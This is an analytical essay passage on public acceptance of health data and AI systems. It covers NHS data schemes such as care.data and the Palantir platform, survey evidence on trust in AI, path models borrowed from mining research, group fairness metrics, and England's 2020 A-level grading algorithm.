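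A better test is whether people accept such a scheme once it has been explained to them. Braunack-Mayer, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *Community views on the secondary use of general practice data*, came close to this in Australia. They showed 2,604 people short videos about what a GP record contains and how others might use it, and warned them that they might still be identified. Over 90 percent would share their record for their own care, but only 36 percent broadly agreed to sharing for research and 45 percent for planning health services. Approval was higher, at about half, when people were asked about purposes rather than recipients. Around a quarter were undecided on many questions, and a substantial minority could not see how the benefits would arise. Better communication might win over some of these people, but it would not obviously win over the discussion-group participants who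 objected to insurers or researchers making a profit.

Poor publicity probably explains why care.data collapsed so fast, but it is much less clear that good publicity would have saved it. An honest leaflet would have had to mention the risk of re-identification and the possible commercial users, which would have given some people their first reason to object.

### Scotland's different route

Scotland, which runs its own health service, took a different approach to the problem in the same years. Carter and colleagues describe the Scottish Health Informatics Programme, whose members worked within existing law instead of asking for a new power. They consulted the public before judging each proposal to link records by its risks. Depending on the case, they could require patients' consent, remove identifying details, or have an authorising body approve the use. In England, by contrast, many NHS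 organisations had treated consent and anonymisation as the only options, although the law allowed for others.

Scotland also has a Public Benefit and Privacy Panel, which includes representatives of the public and examines applications to use NHS Scotland's data. Carter and colleagues distinguish this kind of engagement from public relations, in which experts try to win people over to decisions they have already made. They think a licence requires only that reasonable citizens can see the process and the result as defensible, not that everyone agrees.

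The comparison is suggestive but not a fair test. The Scots approved projects one at a time, while the English proposed to collect nearly everyone's GP record every month, so public acceptance would have been harder to win for the English scheme under any procedure. One of the three writers, Graeme Laurie, also co-wrote the study of the Scottish programme they rely on. Vanclay's warning about silence also applies, since many Scots may not have known about the programme.

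### DeepMind, the pandemic and several publics

Another dispute soon arose at the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. In 2015 it gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warned staff of acute kidney injury. The app used a fixed formula and did not learn from the records. In 2017 the Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because patients could not reasonably have expected this use. Because the trust also lacked part of its legal licence, the case is weaker evidence than care.data that lawful conduct is not enough to win public acceptance.

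*Social license for the use of big data in the COVID-19 era* (Shaw, Sethi and Cassel, 2020) discusses a similar pair of cases in America. Ascension, a large hospital system, shared patient data with Google in apparent secrecy. After journalists revealed the project, it faced a public backlash and a federal investigation. The Mayo Clinic announced its own ten-year collaboration with Google before sharing any data, and this caused little controversy. Shaw and colleagues credit Mayo's openness, although they acknowledge that nobody has measured how far either project had a social licence. Other differences between the two hospital systems may also have affected how the public reacted.

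More usefully, Shaw and colleagues write of "publics" in the plural. During the pandemic, governments wanted people to install apps that recorded whom they had been near, and to let officials use their health data to forecast outbreaks. Many African Americans had good reason to be suspicious, given the history of racism in American medicine. Shaw and colleagues add Indigenous peoples, disabled people and homeless people, who have also faced bias and barriers to care. Many of these communities were among the hardest hit by COVID-19. A tracing app that most people liked could still fail if the people at greatest risk refused to install it.

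Shaw and colleagues nevertheless treat a social licence as something an organisation either has or lacks as a whole. This fits badly with the idea of several publics, because a health service could have permission from most people but not from those whose cooperation matters most. Shaw and colleagues advise organisations to use only the data that the purpose requires, report regularly on what happens to it, and involve the public in a two-way conversation throughout. They point out that limiting the data can bias the resulting model if some kinds are left out.

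### The 2021 plan

In May 2021 NHS Digital, formerly the Information Centre, announced a successor to care.data called General Practice Data for Planning and Research. Collection was due to start on 1 July, but the government moved the date to September and then, in July, postponed the plan indefinitely.

This time there was a running count of refusals. Since 25 May 2018, patients in England have been able to use the national data opt-out to stop the NHS from sharing their confidential information for purposes beyond their own care. NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* has daily counts from 12 May 2021, when staff started monitoring the effect of the new plan. James Frith, the health innovation minister, told MPs in 2026 that the plan had pushed the opt-out rate from below 1 percent to above 5 percent. His starting figure looks too low; medConfidential (2026), a privacy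 campaign group, describes a rise from 3 to 5 percent. Even that smaller rise would mean more than a million people refused.

Few of the patients who opted out have changed their minds. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* puts the number of opt-outs in November 2024 at 3,619,104, or 5.40 percent of registered patients. An opt-out stays in force until the patient reverses it, so some of this is inertia and not continuing distrust. It is also unclear how much the opt-outs harm research. medConfidential argues that the best evidence shows no material effect. According to *Challenges in understanding inequities in help-seeking for possible cancer symptoms*, the consequences are not yet fully clear, but opt-out rates vary by age, sex and region, which could bias studies and make their results less general.

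The 2021 plan also leaves unclear whether the problem was bad publicity or a missing social licence, because critics again complained of poor transparency and too little engagement. The NHS drew these complaints even after seven years and a public failure.

### Palantir and the Federated Data Platform

The current dispute is about the supplier of NHS England's Federated Data Platform. In November 2023 NHS England awarded the contract to a group of firms led by Palantir, an American data company known for its military and intelligence work. Powell (2026) explains for Parliament in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that the software sits on top of hospitals' existing systems and gives staff a single view of them, for example when they schedule operations. Each hospital trust controls its own version. NHS England runs a national one, and local bodies remove names and NHS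 numbers before they share data with it. The contract began in March 2024 and runs for an initial three years, with extensions possible up to seven.

The people who run the service have largely adopted the scheme. According to a ministerial answer published by UK Parliament, 168 trusts have signed up. Whether it works is disputed. In response to findings of "no improvement", Koopman (2026), in *NHS data counters claims*, reports NHS figures showing that the software cut delays by as much as 28 percent. Imperial College London is leading an independent review, with its final report due in 2029.

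Trust was damaged again in July 2026, when NHS England conceded that its paperwork had not disclosed that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data (Stan, 2026, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data*). Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health records, had warned about public concern in *The NHS Federated Data Platform* (2023), three months before the contract award, citing the 2021 plan as a precedent.

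Frith wrote to the Commons health committee in August 2026 that he was worried about "mistrust of Palantir" and its effect on people's willingness to share data. He reported about 20,000 extra opt-outs when the NHS announced the platform in 2023 and about 60,000 in the four months before his letter (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*). He attributed the recent rise to media interest, not to anything the programme had done. Those 60,000 opt-outs amount to roughly 0.1 percent of the population and less than 2 percent of the opt-outs already on record in 2024. Another 44,000 people had lodged formal objections under data protection law by the end of September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Palantir NHS data platform*).

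Opting out is also a poor way to refuse Palantir. The national opt-out covers uses beyond a patient's own care, and scheduling an operation counts as part of that care. Someone who opts out in protest at the company may therefore withdraw their record from medical research while the hospital continues to use the platform for their care.

Not everyone who opts out objects to sharing. In the survey behind Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 64 percent of people who said they had opted out were confident that the NHS protected their data well, compared with 52 percent of all respondents. But 41 percent of those comfortable with the use of their own data also said they had opted out. The official rate is only about 5 percent, so many respondents had probably mistaken some other choice for the national opt-out.

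Two parliamentary committees recommended ending the contract at the first opportunity, in 2027. In October Byrne advised ministers to give public and professional trust "substantial weight" when they choose suppliers, but did not recommend a particular outcome (National Data Guardian, *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP*, 2026). On 16 November Frith told MPs that Palantir would keep the work until 2029 and that the search for a successor would begin in the second half of 2027. He did not say whether Palantir could bid again, according to Stan's *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (2026). In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026), written for the campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty welcomed the end date but complained about the two extra years.

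Public dislike had much less effect here than in 2014. The NHS could not fill the care.data database if patients and GPs resisted, but hospitals can run Palantir's software without asking patients.

GP records may yet bring the two disputes together. When the NHS set up the platform, ministers promised MPs that GP data would stay out of the national version. *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data* (Campbell, 2026), also written for Foxglove, describes a briefing that a Palantir executive sent to a minister in February 2026. The company called the case for joining GP and hospital data "unarguable" but warned that the politics was "not straightforward".

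Meanwhile, the government is taking a Health Bill through Parliament to create a single record for every patient in England. The PoliticsHome opinion article *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) argues that the record's success depends on writing trust and patients' rights into the bill. At present, each GP practice decides what to share from its records and is legally responsible for that decision. In *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, Ali (2026), a trainee GP in London, fears that a proposed change would pass this control from clinicians to politicians.

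## How acceptance is measured and what predicts it

The NHS opt-out figures record actual refusals. Most organisations that deploy AI publish no such figures, and many give people no way to refuse. Researchers therefore usually study acceptance by asking people for their opinions, and the results depend heavily on the questions.

### Levels of concern, trust and acceptance

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults about the growing use of AI in daily life. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that 52 percent were more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021. For the first time, more than half of people under 30 took this view. In the same poll, 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next two decades, and 5 percent expected more.

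Pew asked whether people were concerned about AI, and people can be concerned while still trusting and accepting it. Its results therefore do not establish Tangermann's conclusion that the more people see of AI, the less they trust it.

Opinion elsewhere is more mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) brings together international polls, most of them from 2024 and 2025. In spring 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries and found that 59 percent thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. It also found that 53 percent were excited by them and 52 percent were nervous, so some must have been both. In 2022, 39 percent were nervous, although Ipsos has changed its list of countries since then. In 2025 people in China and Indonesia were the most excited, while North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

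The largest academic survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by a University of Melbourne team with partial funding from the consulting firm KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, with at least 1,001 in each, and was conducted online between November 2024 and January 2025. Overall, 46 percent of people trusted AI systems and 72 percent accepted their use, so at least 26 percent accepted AI without trusting it. In advanced economies, 39 percent trusted AI and 65 percent accepted it, compared with 57 and 84 percent in emerging economies.

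Part of that gap may come from the samples. Online panels in emerging economies overrepresent educated, urban and affluent people, and in this survey high earners were twice as likely as low earners to trust AI. The gap between the two groups of countries remained after Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education. They do not report adjusting for income, although they name it as one of the two characteristics most strongly linked to people's attitudes.

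### How the question changes the answer

In spring 2025, Ipsos found that 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", the lowest share in any country it surveyed. Pew found that 44 percent trusted it to do so "effectively". Stanford HAI presents both figures. Someone might well expect a government to regulate effectively but not responsibly, or the reverse. But the two organisations also questioned different people, so the wording may not explain the whole 13-point gap. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of the same sample.

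Measured support for AI regulation also depends on the answers a survey offers. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70 percent of people thought AI needed regulation. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, only 41 percent chose regulation when asked whether it was more important to advance science and medicine through AI or to protect industries through regulation. That question set regulation against medical progress and described it as a benefit to industries, which are not what most people hope regulation will protect. A third survey, covering all 50 American states, asked whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough. Too far was the answer of 27 percent and not far enough of 41 percent, while more than a third were not sure. In a survey without a "not sure" option, these people have to choose one of the other answers.

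Survey results also depend on how researchers group the answers. Gillespie and colleagues describe 54 percent of people as "wary" of trusting AI, but that figure combines people who were unsure with people who were unwilling. They also report that 72 percent of people accept AI, although most people's acceptance was low or moderate. On their five-point acceptance scale, the average was 2.7 in both the United States and the United Kingdom, and 3.9 in Nigeria. Someone could accurately describe these results as showing that most people worldwide accept AI, or that most are not very enthusiastic about it.

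Asking directly whether people "trust AI" leaves each respondent to decide what that means. Gillespie and colleagues instead combined seven questions about willingness to be vulnerable, such as whether people would rely on a system's output or give it information about themselves. Nine other questions measured perceived trustworthiness, such as whether people thought AI was accurate and safe. Scores were higher for trustworthiness than for trust, as one would expect, since people can think well of a system without making themselves vulnerable to it. Willingness to be vulnerable also varies with what people are asked to do. With AI in healthcare, 57 percent would share information but only 48 percent would rely on the result.

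### The technology, its makers and its regulators

People can like an AI product but distrust the company behind it. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and America in which people distrusted both AI and the executives promoting it. Ipsos figures for 2025 show slightly less trust in companies than in AI, with 55 percent trusting AI not to discriminate and 48 percent trusting that companies using AI will protect their personal data.

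The survey by Gillespie and colleagues cannot establish whether people trust AI systems or big technology companies more, because it counted the answers differently. The order seems to be reversed in this survey: in advanced economies, 64 percent had confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, while 39 percent trusted AI systems. But the 64 percent includes people with "moderate" confidence, and the 39 percent excludes people who gave a neutral answer.

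Comparisons between institutions are safer, because respondents rated them all on the same scale. Universities and healthcare organisations scored highest, with at least 78 percent of respondents having moderate or greater confidence in them. Governments scored lowest in both advanced economies (58 percent) and emerging ones (65 percent). A hospital that wants to use AI therefore starts with more goodwill than a ministry or a retailer, but it can lose some through its choice of supplier, as the NHS did with Palantir.

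Trust in regulators varies even more. Ipsos found that 81 percent of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, 50 points more than in the United States. In a Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Enforceable legal protections for patients would therefore reassure people in some countries far more than in others.

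### Which methods can show causes

Polls can estimate how many people hold an opinion, and repeated polls can track changes in that number, but they cannot show what caused the opinion. If people who trust AI also accept it, trust may lead to acceptance, acceptance may lead to trust, or something else may lead to both.

Path analysis is a way of arranging such associations. Researchers measure several attitudes in the same people, draw arrows between the ones they think influence each other, and use software to estimate a number, called a coefficient, for each arrow. Most published coefficients are standardised, meaning that they are expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. A coefficient of 0.4 from trust to acceptance means that someone whose trust is one standard deviation higher tends to have acceptance 0.4 standard deviations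 higher, if the other attitudes in the model are the same. The researchers decide which way the arrows point, usually from theory. If they reversed an arrow, the software would still produce a coefficient, and the new model might fit the answers just as well.

Vignette experiments can show cause and effect. Researchers write two or more versions of a short story or letter and give each participant one at random. Random allocation makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and liking for technology, so a difference in their answers must come from the text or from chance. Aoki used this method for the Japanese nursing plans, telling only some participants that a human remained involved. Its weakness is that participants react to a few sentences about an imaginary situation, without real experiences such as waiting three weeks for an appeal or hearing what their neighbours think.

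In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random. For example, each participant might choose between two AI systems for reading scans, which vary in how accurate they are, whether a doctor checks the result, and whether a company may keep the scans. After thousands of choices, researchers can compare how often people picked systems with and without a doctor's check. They can also estimate how much accuracy people would give up to have the check.

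Conjoint experiments are good at measuring trade-offs, which polls tend to miss because respondents can ask for everything at once. But participants who would refuse both systems they are shown must still pick one unless the researchers allow "neither", and without that option the method cannot detect a missing social licence. Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the participants favour a company's involvement and half oppose it equally strongly, the average effect is zero.

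### What predicts acceptance of a mine

Mining researchers used path models of social licence well before anyone applied them to AI. In *The paths to social licence to operate*, Moffat and Zhang (2014) studied an Australian mining region over time. They found that three factors affected acceptance through how trustworthy residents judged the company to be: the mine's harm to social infrastructure, contact quality (how well residents thought their dealings with company staff had gone), and procedural fairness in those dealings. On this model, a company that wants acceptance has to limit the damage it does, treat people decently and listen to them.

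Following the same people over time helps to show which attitude came first, and a later attitude cannot cause an earlier one. But it does not rule out a common cause. For example, a resident whose family depends on the mine for wages may, because of that dependence, get on better with its staff, find the company more trustworthy and accept the mine.

In 2015 Airong Zhang and colleagues extended the model to the general public in Australia, China and Chile, most of whom would never deal with a mining company in person. They added distributive fairness and confidence in governance, meaning people's belief that laws and regulators can hold the industry to account. Both predicted trust in the industry, which predicted acceptance. This version is closer to the case of data-driven AI, where few people meet the deployer's staff.

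McCrea, Walton and Measham (2018), of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, later tested part of this reasoning in an experiment reported in *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects*. They asked people in regional Australia to imagine that they lived near a proposed mine and had received a letter from a fictitious company. They report a sample of 1,221, although their four groups add up to 1,121. One group read a basic letter announcing the project and a public meeting. Another read the same letter with an added paragraph saying that independent research predicted 200 to 400 lasting local jobs.

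A third group read about governance. The company promised a nine-member committee that would include five residents and publish its minutes. The letter described the state's environmental law and its heavy penalties, and explained how residents could comment on the company's environmental plan. The last group received both kinds of information.

The governance information raised trust in the company, perceived procedural fairness and acceptance of the mine, and reduced people's intention to oppose it. It did not make them more likely to say they would take part, so they seem to have liked the idea of a committee but not wanted to join it. In an earlier CSIRO experiment with city residents, such information also improved attitudes.

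The jobs paragraph made people expect more benefits, and more of them thought their area would get a fair share, but it had no significant effect on trust or acceptance. Yet when McCrea and colleagues fitted a path model to the same participants' answers, perceived benefits came out as the most important influence on acceptance. If that influence were causal, the jobs paragraph should also have raised acceptance.

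The two results are less contradictory than they look. Suppose the paragraph raised perceived benefits by 0.2 standard deviations, and perceived benefits do affect acceptance with a coefficient of 0.5. Acceptance would then rise by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 standard deviations, an effect the experiment would more likely than not have missed with about 560 people in each half of the sample. The governance text was also much longer, and McCrea and colleagues acknowledge that the modest job figures may have been a weaker stimulus. The experiment establishes that governance information had an effect, but it does not disprove the path model, whose ranking of benefits above governance remains untested.

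The governance result also suggests that people's perceptions of a company may not track its conduct. The company was fictional, so people had no conduct to judge, yet a page of promises slightly raised their trust and acceptance. The same page would presumably have had the same immediate effect if it had come from a company that meant to break every promise.

People also found coal seam gas less acceptable than iron ore, coal or the metals used in electronics, which were about equally acceptable, even though the company's letters were otherwise similar. The information had much the same effect for all four, so it could improve opinions of a gas project without removing the extra objection to gas.

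### What predicts acceptance of AI

Gillespie and colleagues built a comparable model for AI, and cite a 2015 paper by Zhang and Moffat as a source for their survey questions. They used structural equation modelling, a form of path analysis that allows for measurement error. In their model, four drivers predict both trust and acceptance, and trust also predicts acceptance.

The strongest driver is the "institutional pathway", which combines the belief that current laws and safeguards make AI safe with confidence in governments, companies, universities and health services to use AI in the public's interest. Its coefficient on trust is 0.62, and the coefficient of trust on acceptance is 0.43, so its indirect effect on acceptance is 0.62 × 0.43 = 0.27. If one person scores one standard deviation higher than another on the institutional pathway, the model predicts that their trust will be 0.62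 standard deviations higher and that this extra trust will raise their acceptance by 0.27 standard deviations. The pathway also has a direct coefficient of 0.17 on acceptance, which brings its total effect to 0.44.

The other drivers are the benefits people expect from AI, their knowledge of it and the risks they perceive. The same calculation gives these results:

| Driver | Effect on trust | Effect on acceptance through trust | Direct effect on acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
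|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith in institutions | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge and training | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

About 60 percent of the institutional effect passes through trust, compared with less than a third of the effect of expected benefits. This is consistent with some people using AI because it is convenient without trusting it more as a result.

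The tiny effect of perceived risks is surprising, given how worried people are. Gillespie and colleagues use it to explain why people use AI despite their fears. The effect may be small partly for a statistical reason. About four in five people were concerned about risks, and an attitude that nearly everyone shares can explain little of why some people accept AI and others do not. The coefficient would then be a poor guide to what would happen if the risks themselves grew or shrank.

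The biggest survey of trust in AI does not directly test whether fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics win acceptance, because none of them is among its four drivers. The nearest driver is the belief in safeguards. Donghee Shin, a communication researcher, has come closer to a direct test. Shin and Park (2019), in *Role of fairness, accountability, and transparency in algorithmic affordance*, surveyed users of algorithmic services and linked their perceptions of these three principles to trust. Shin's *User Perceptions of Algorithmic Decisions in the Personalized AI System* (2020) added explainability, so the "E" in its version of FATE does not stand for ethics. Both studies covered people who already used a service, much as the research before care.data covered people who had already volunteered. People who never signed up, or whose records went into a model without their knowledge,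 may judge differently.

Gillespie and colleagues also asked whether each of eight assurances would make people more willing to trust an AI system. The most popular was a right to opt out of having one's data used, at 86 percent. Clear accountability if something went wrong got 82 percent, and an independent third party's assurance came last with 74 percent. This gives modest support to the hope that outside inspectors can tie public perceptions of AI to how organisations actually behave. But hardly anyone would say that a safeguard made them less trusting, and respondents had no reason to consider its drawbacks. The percentages are similar for very different assurances, which may show only that people like safeguards. Experiments that vary a single principle are a better test of its effect.

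### One questionnaire for cause and effect

In survey models of this kind, the same person reports both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, usually within a few minutes. A general liking for AI could therefore produce both answers, as general attitudes may do in surveys about food technologies. Someone who likes AI will tend to approve of the laws, the companies and the systems, so the answers will be correlated even if none of these beliefs influences the others.

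This can reproduce the published numbers. Leave out the three smaller drivers for simplicity, and suppose that liking for AI has a correlation of 0.71 with faith in institutions, 0.87 with trust and 0.61 with acceptance. Suppose also that nothing else connects the three. Multiplying these figures in pairs gives the correlations that a survey would find:

- institutions and trust: 0.71 × 0.87 = 0.62
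- trust and acceptance: 0.87 × 0.61 = 0.53
- institutions and acceptance: 0.71 × 0.61 = 0.43

A path analysis of these correlations would give the same coefficients as the Melbourne model: 0.62 from institutions to trust, 0.43 from trust to acceptance and 0.17 directly from institutions to acceptance. Yet in this imaginary population, a government could pass excellent AI laws and convince everyone that they were excellent without changing trust or acceptance. The real population may not be like this, but the three coefficients are not enough to rule it out.

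Some of the questions make the problem worse. For example, agreeing that there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable with the use of AI" is already close to accepting AI. The model explains 79 percent of the variation between people in trust and 72 percent in acceptance, which is unusually high for attitudes. The CSIRO mining model has nearly identical figures, 79 and 71 percent. The researchers treat the high figures as a strength, but they may also mean that the questions overlap.

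It is also unclear what people were judging when they rated the law. In the same survey, 83 percent were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, so they can hardly have based their opinion of the safeguards on knowledge of them. Gillespie and colleagues also found that people in countries under the European Union's AI Act thought their regulation no more adequate than people in other advanced economies did. They point out that their fieldwork ended before the Act's first obligations applied, so the finding does not show how well the Act works. It does show that passing a law, without visible enforcement, had not changed how adequate people thought regulation was, which is the belief that supposedly drives trust.

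The mining research gives direct evidence that a person's general outlook can influence many of their answers at once. McCrea and colleagues asked participants about their view of nature, and 46 percent chose the statement that the environment is fragile and needs large changes in human behaviour to protect it. Although the researchers had allocated the letters at random, these participants rated the mine significantly worse on every measure except their intention to seek information. They trusted the company less, thought the process less fair and expected fewer benefits.

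Country averages in the AI survey follow a similar pattern. On seven-point scales, Indians averaged 5.2 for trust in AI and 5.3 for the adequacy of safeguards, while New Zealanders averaged 3.6 and 3.2. Both countries averaged 3.4 out of 5 for concern about risks, which suggests that Indians do not simply agree with survey statements more readily. Indians may have better reasons for confidence, or a more favourable view of AI may influence their opinion of everything related to it.

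The mining researchers reduced the problem by surveying the same people again later and by randomly assigning the information they received. Researchers could also measure the cause without asking the respondents. For example, auditors could score how well each of 50 hospitals governs its AI, and researchers could survey each hospital's patients or count how many opted out. Neither the CSIRO model nor the Melbourne one measures conduct this way, so they can test whether perceptions correlate with trust and acceptance, but not whether good conduct produces those perceptions.

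Changes over time allow a rough check on the Melbourne model. Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. By the end of 2024, people's willingness to rely on AI had fallen from 4.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale. Their opinion of the safeguards stayed at 4.0, so it cannot account for the fall. The researchers suggest that willingness fell because people had experienced the technology's errors firsthand. The proportion of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent. Within each survey, people who trusted AI at work tended to use it more, but between the two surveys use rose as trust fell.

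## Fairness: outcomes, procedures and self-interest

Experiments can test the effect of fairness more directly than the Melbourne survey did, but "fair" has more than one meaning. Engineers use the word for a measure they can calculate from a system's results, while the people the system judges also care about their own outcome and how the decision was made.

Engineers usually judge fairness by comparing groups, such as men and women. A system has equal selection rates, or "demographic parity", if the same share of each group gets the job, loan or place on offer. It has equal error rates if it turns down the same share of deserving people in each group and accepts the same share of undeserving ones. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 39 studies of how people judge algorithms, cites an earlier count of more than 20 definitions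 of fairness, many of them incompatible.

The categories used to describe people's judgements of fairness come from research on how employees see their employers. Distributive fairness concerns who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens. Procedural fairness concerns how decisions are made, for example whether the decision-maker applies the rules consistently and will reverse mistaken decisions. Employees also expect to be respected as individuals, which includes respect for their privacy when an algorithm makes the decision.

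### A system that passes one test and fails another

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and a program decides whom to interview. In group A, 50 applicants are suitable, but in group B only 20 are, perhaps because fewer could afford the training. The program invites 80 percent of the suitable applicants and 10 percent of the unsuitable ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
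|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable applicants invited | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 50 | 80 |
| Unsuitable applicants invited | 5 | 8 |
| Total invited | 45 | 24 |

The error rates are equal, but the program invites 45 percent of group A and 24 percent of group B, so it fails the test of equal selection rates. If the firm invited 45 people from group B instead, at least 25 of them would be unsuitable, because the group has only 20 suitable people. Those 25 are 31 percent of the group's 80 unsuitable applicants, compared with 10 percent in group A. Whenever one group has a larger share of suitable people, a program can pass both tests only if it invites suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate.

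Each applicant sees only her own result. If members of groups A and B compared results, they might discover that group B had got about half as many interviews, but not that the error rates were equal, because nobody knows which of the rejected applicants would have done the job well. The four suitable people in group B whom the program rejected would get little comfort from hearing that it rejects suitable people in group A at the same rate.

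Studies of public preferences do not settle which test of fairness to use. Starke and colleagues review an experiment on predicting crime and skin cancer in which most people's choices came closest to equal selection rates. But Sengewald, Schlichter and colleagues, in *Human perceptions of fairness*, found that 258 people judging invitations to job interviews thought equal selection rates less fair than a rule that considered who was eligible. In another study that Starke and colleagues review, people who understood a mathematical definition of fairness were more likely to reject it.

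### The A-level algorithm

In August 2020 about 275,000 English pupils got A-level grades from an algorithm whose designers had worked to make it fair. A levels are exams that pupils usually take at 18, and university places often depend on them. The government had cancelled the exams that March because of COVID-19, but it still wanted pupils to get grades and the national results to be similar to those of other years.

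Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how England's exams regulator used teachers' judgements to award grades. Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The proposed grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 percent. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how each pupil would do on a good day. Ofqual also worried that pupils with strict teachers would lose out to those with optimistic ones. It trusted teachers' rankings more than their predictions, so in all but small classes it kept the rankings and dropped the proposed grades.

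Ofqual illustrates the method with a school that has 35 pupils in a subject:

1. Over the previous three years, 6 of the school's 89 pupils in the subject got an A*, or 6.7 percent.
2. This year's pupils did better than their predecessors in the exams they took at 16. Going by national patterns, 6.5 percent of pupils like them would get an A*, compared with 5.2 percent of pupils like their predecessors.
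3. Ofqual adds this difference to the school's record, but first multiplies it by 0.89, because it has earlier results for only 89 percent of this year's pupils. The school's share of A*s becomes 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9 percent.
4. After doing the same for every grade, Ofqual works down the teachers' ranking. The top three pupils get an A*, the next five get an A, and so on down to the 35th, who gets a U, meaning ungraded.

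Ofqual then moved some pupils near the boundaries up or down to bring each subject's national results into line. Unless this adjustment raised their grade, the 35th pupil would get a U whatever grade the teacher had proposed, because some pupils at the school had failed in earlier years. And if nobody there had got an A* in the previous three years, the best pupil could get one only if this year's class had done better at 16 than earlier classes.

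Small classes were an exception, because a handful of past results predicts very little. In classes of five or fewer, pupils kept their teachers' generous grades, and in classes of up to 15 those grades carried some weight. This particularly helped private schools. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), about 8 percent of private schools' entries came from the smallest classes, compared with under 1 percent of entries from sixth-form colleges, which are large state colleges for pupils over 16.

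The algorithm lowered 39.1 percent of the 718,276 grades that teachers had proposed and raised 2.2 percent. Most of the lowered grades fell by one step, but about 25,000 fell by two or more. Because most pupils take several subjects, about two-thirds of all pupils had at least one grade lowered.

The results were fair by Ofqual's own measures. The share of grades at A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019, and Ofqual found no evidence of bias against any group. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports that adjustments were similar overall for richer and poorer pupils, but larger for richer pupils at the top grades and for poorer pupils at lower grades.

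Pupils compared their grades with what their teachers thought they would get, and perhaps with what a university had asked for. They had no reason to compare them with the national results of 2019. The algorithm was also far better at predicting how many pupils would get each grade than which pupils would get it. Ofqual tested it on the 2019 results and reported that, in 51 of 55 subjects, its predictions were within one grade of the actual grade for more than 90 percent of pupils. But a pupil can miss a university place by one grade.

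The other three nations of the United Kingdom used similar methods and had to drop them too. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) reviews all four cases. Before results day, the regulators had checked the results thoroughly for groups but had done little to check them for individuals. Many people believed that the method had penalised poorer pupils, although the regulators' analysis showed that the gaps between groups had not widened. The reviewers thought this belief was a key cause of the anger.

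On 17 August, four days after the results came out, Ofqual announced that pupils would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. For 97.8 percent of entries, this was the teacher's grade. The share of grades at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019.

By one measure, the new grades were slightly less equal between types of school than the algorithm's grades, which the public had rejected. In 2019, the share of grades at A or above was 23.8 percentage points higher in private schools than in comprehensive schools. The gap was 26.6 points under the algorithm and 27.7 after the reversal. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

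The reversal could have appealed to pupils out of self-interest, since no grades fell and many rose. It could also have appealed to them because of the procedure, since someone who knew the pupil now chose the grade, which had previously been calculated from the school's past results. We cannot tell from the events of that August which reason mattered more.

### Passing, failing and fairness ratings

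Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, varied the outcome and the procedure separately. They analysed responses from 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They told the workers that the site was testing an algorithm to award its Master qualification, which gives access to better-paid work.

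Each worker read how an organisation had built the algorithm and saw a table of its error rates. Some saw rates that were nearly the same for every group. Others saw a biased algorithm, which erred for 2.6 percent of men and 10.7 percent of women, with similar disparities by age and race. The workers then entered their ID numbers, supposedly so that the algorithm could look up their records, and were told whether they had passed. Wang and colleagues had actually chosen the result at random. Afterwards, the workers answered six questions about fairness on a seven-point scale.

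Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.03 points less fair than workers who passed, and biased error rates lowered the rating by 0.40 points. On these estimates, someone who passed under a biased algorithm would rate it about 0.6 points fairer than someone who failed would rate an unbiased one. Who had built the algorithm, whether it used machine learning and whether staff reviewed its decisions made no significant difference on average. All the development factors together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. But bias lowered ratings more when an outside company had built the algorithm than when the organisation's own staff had.

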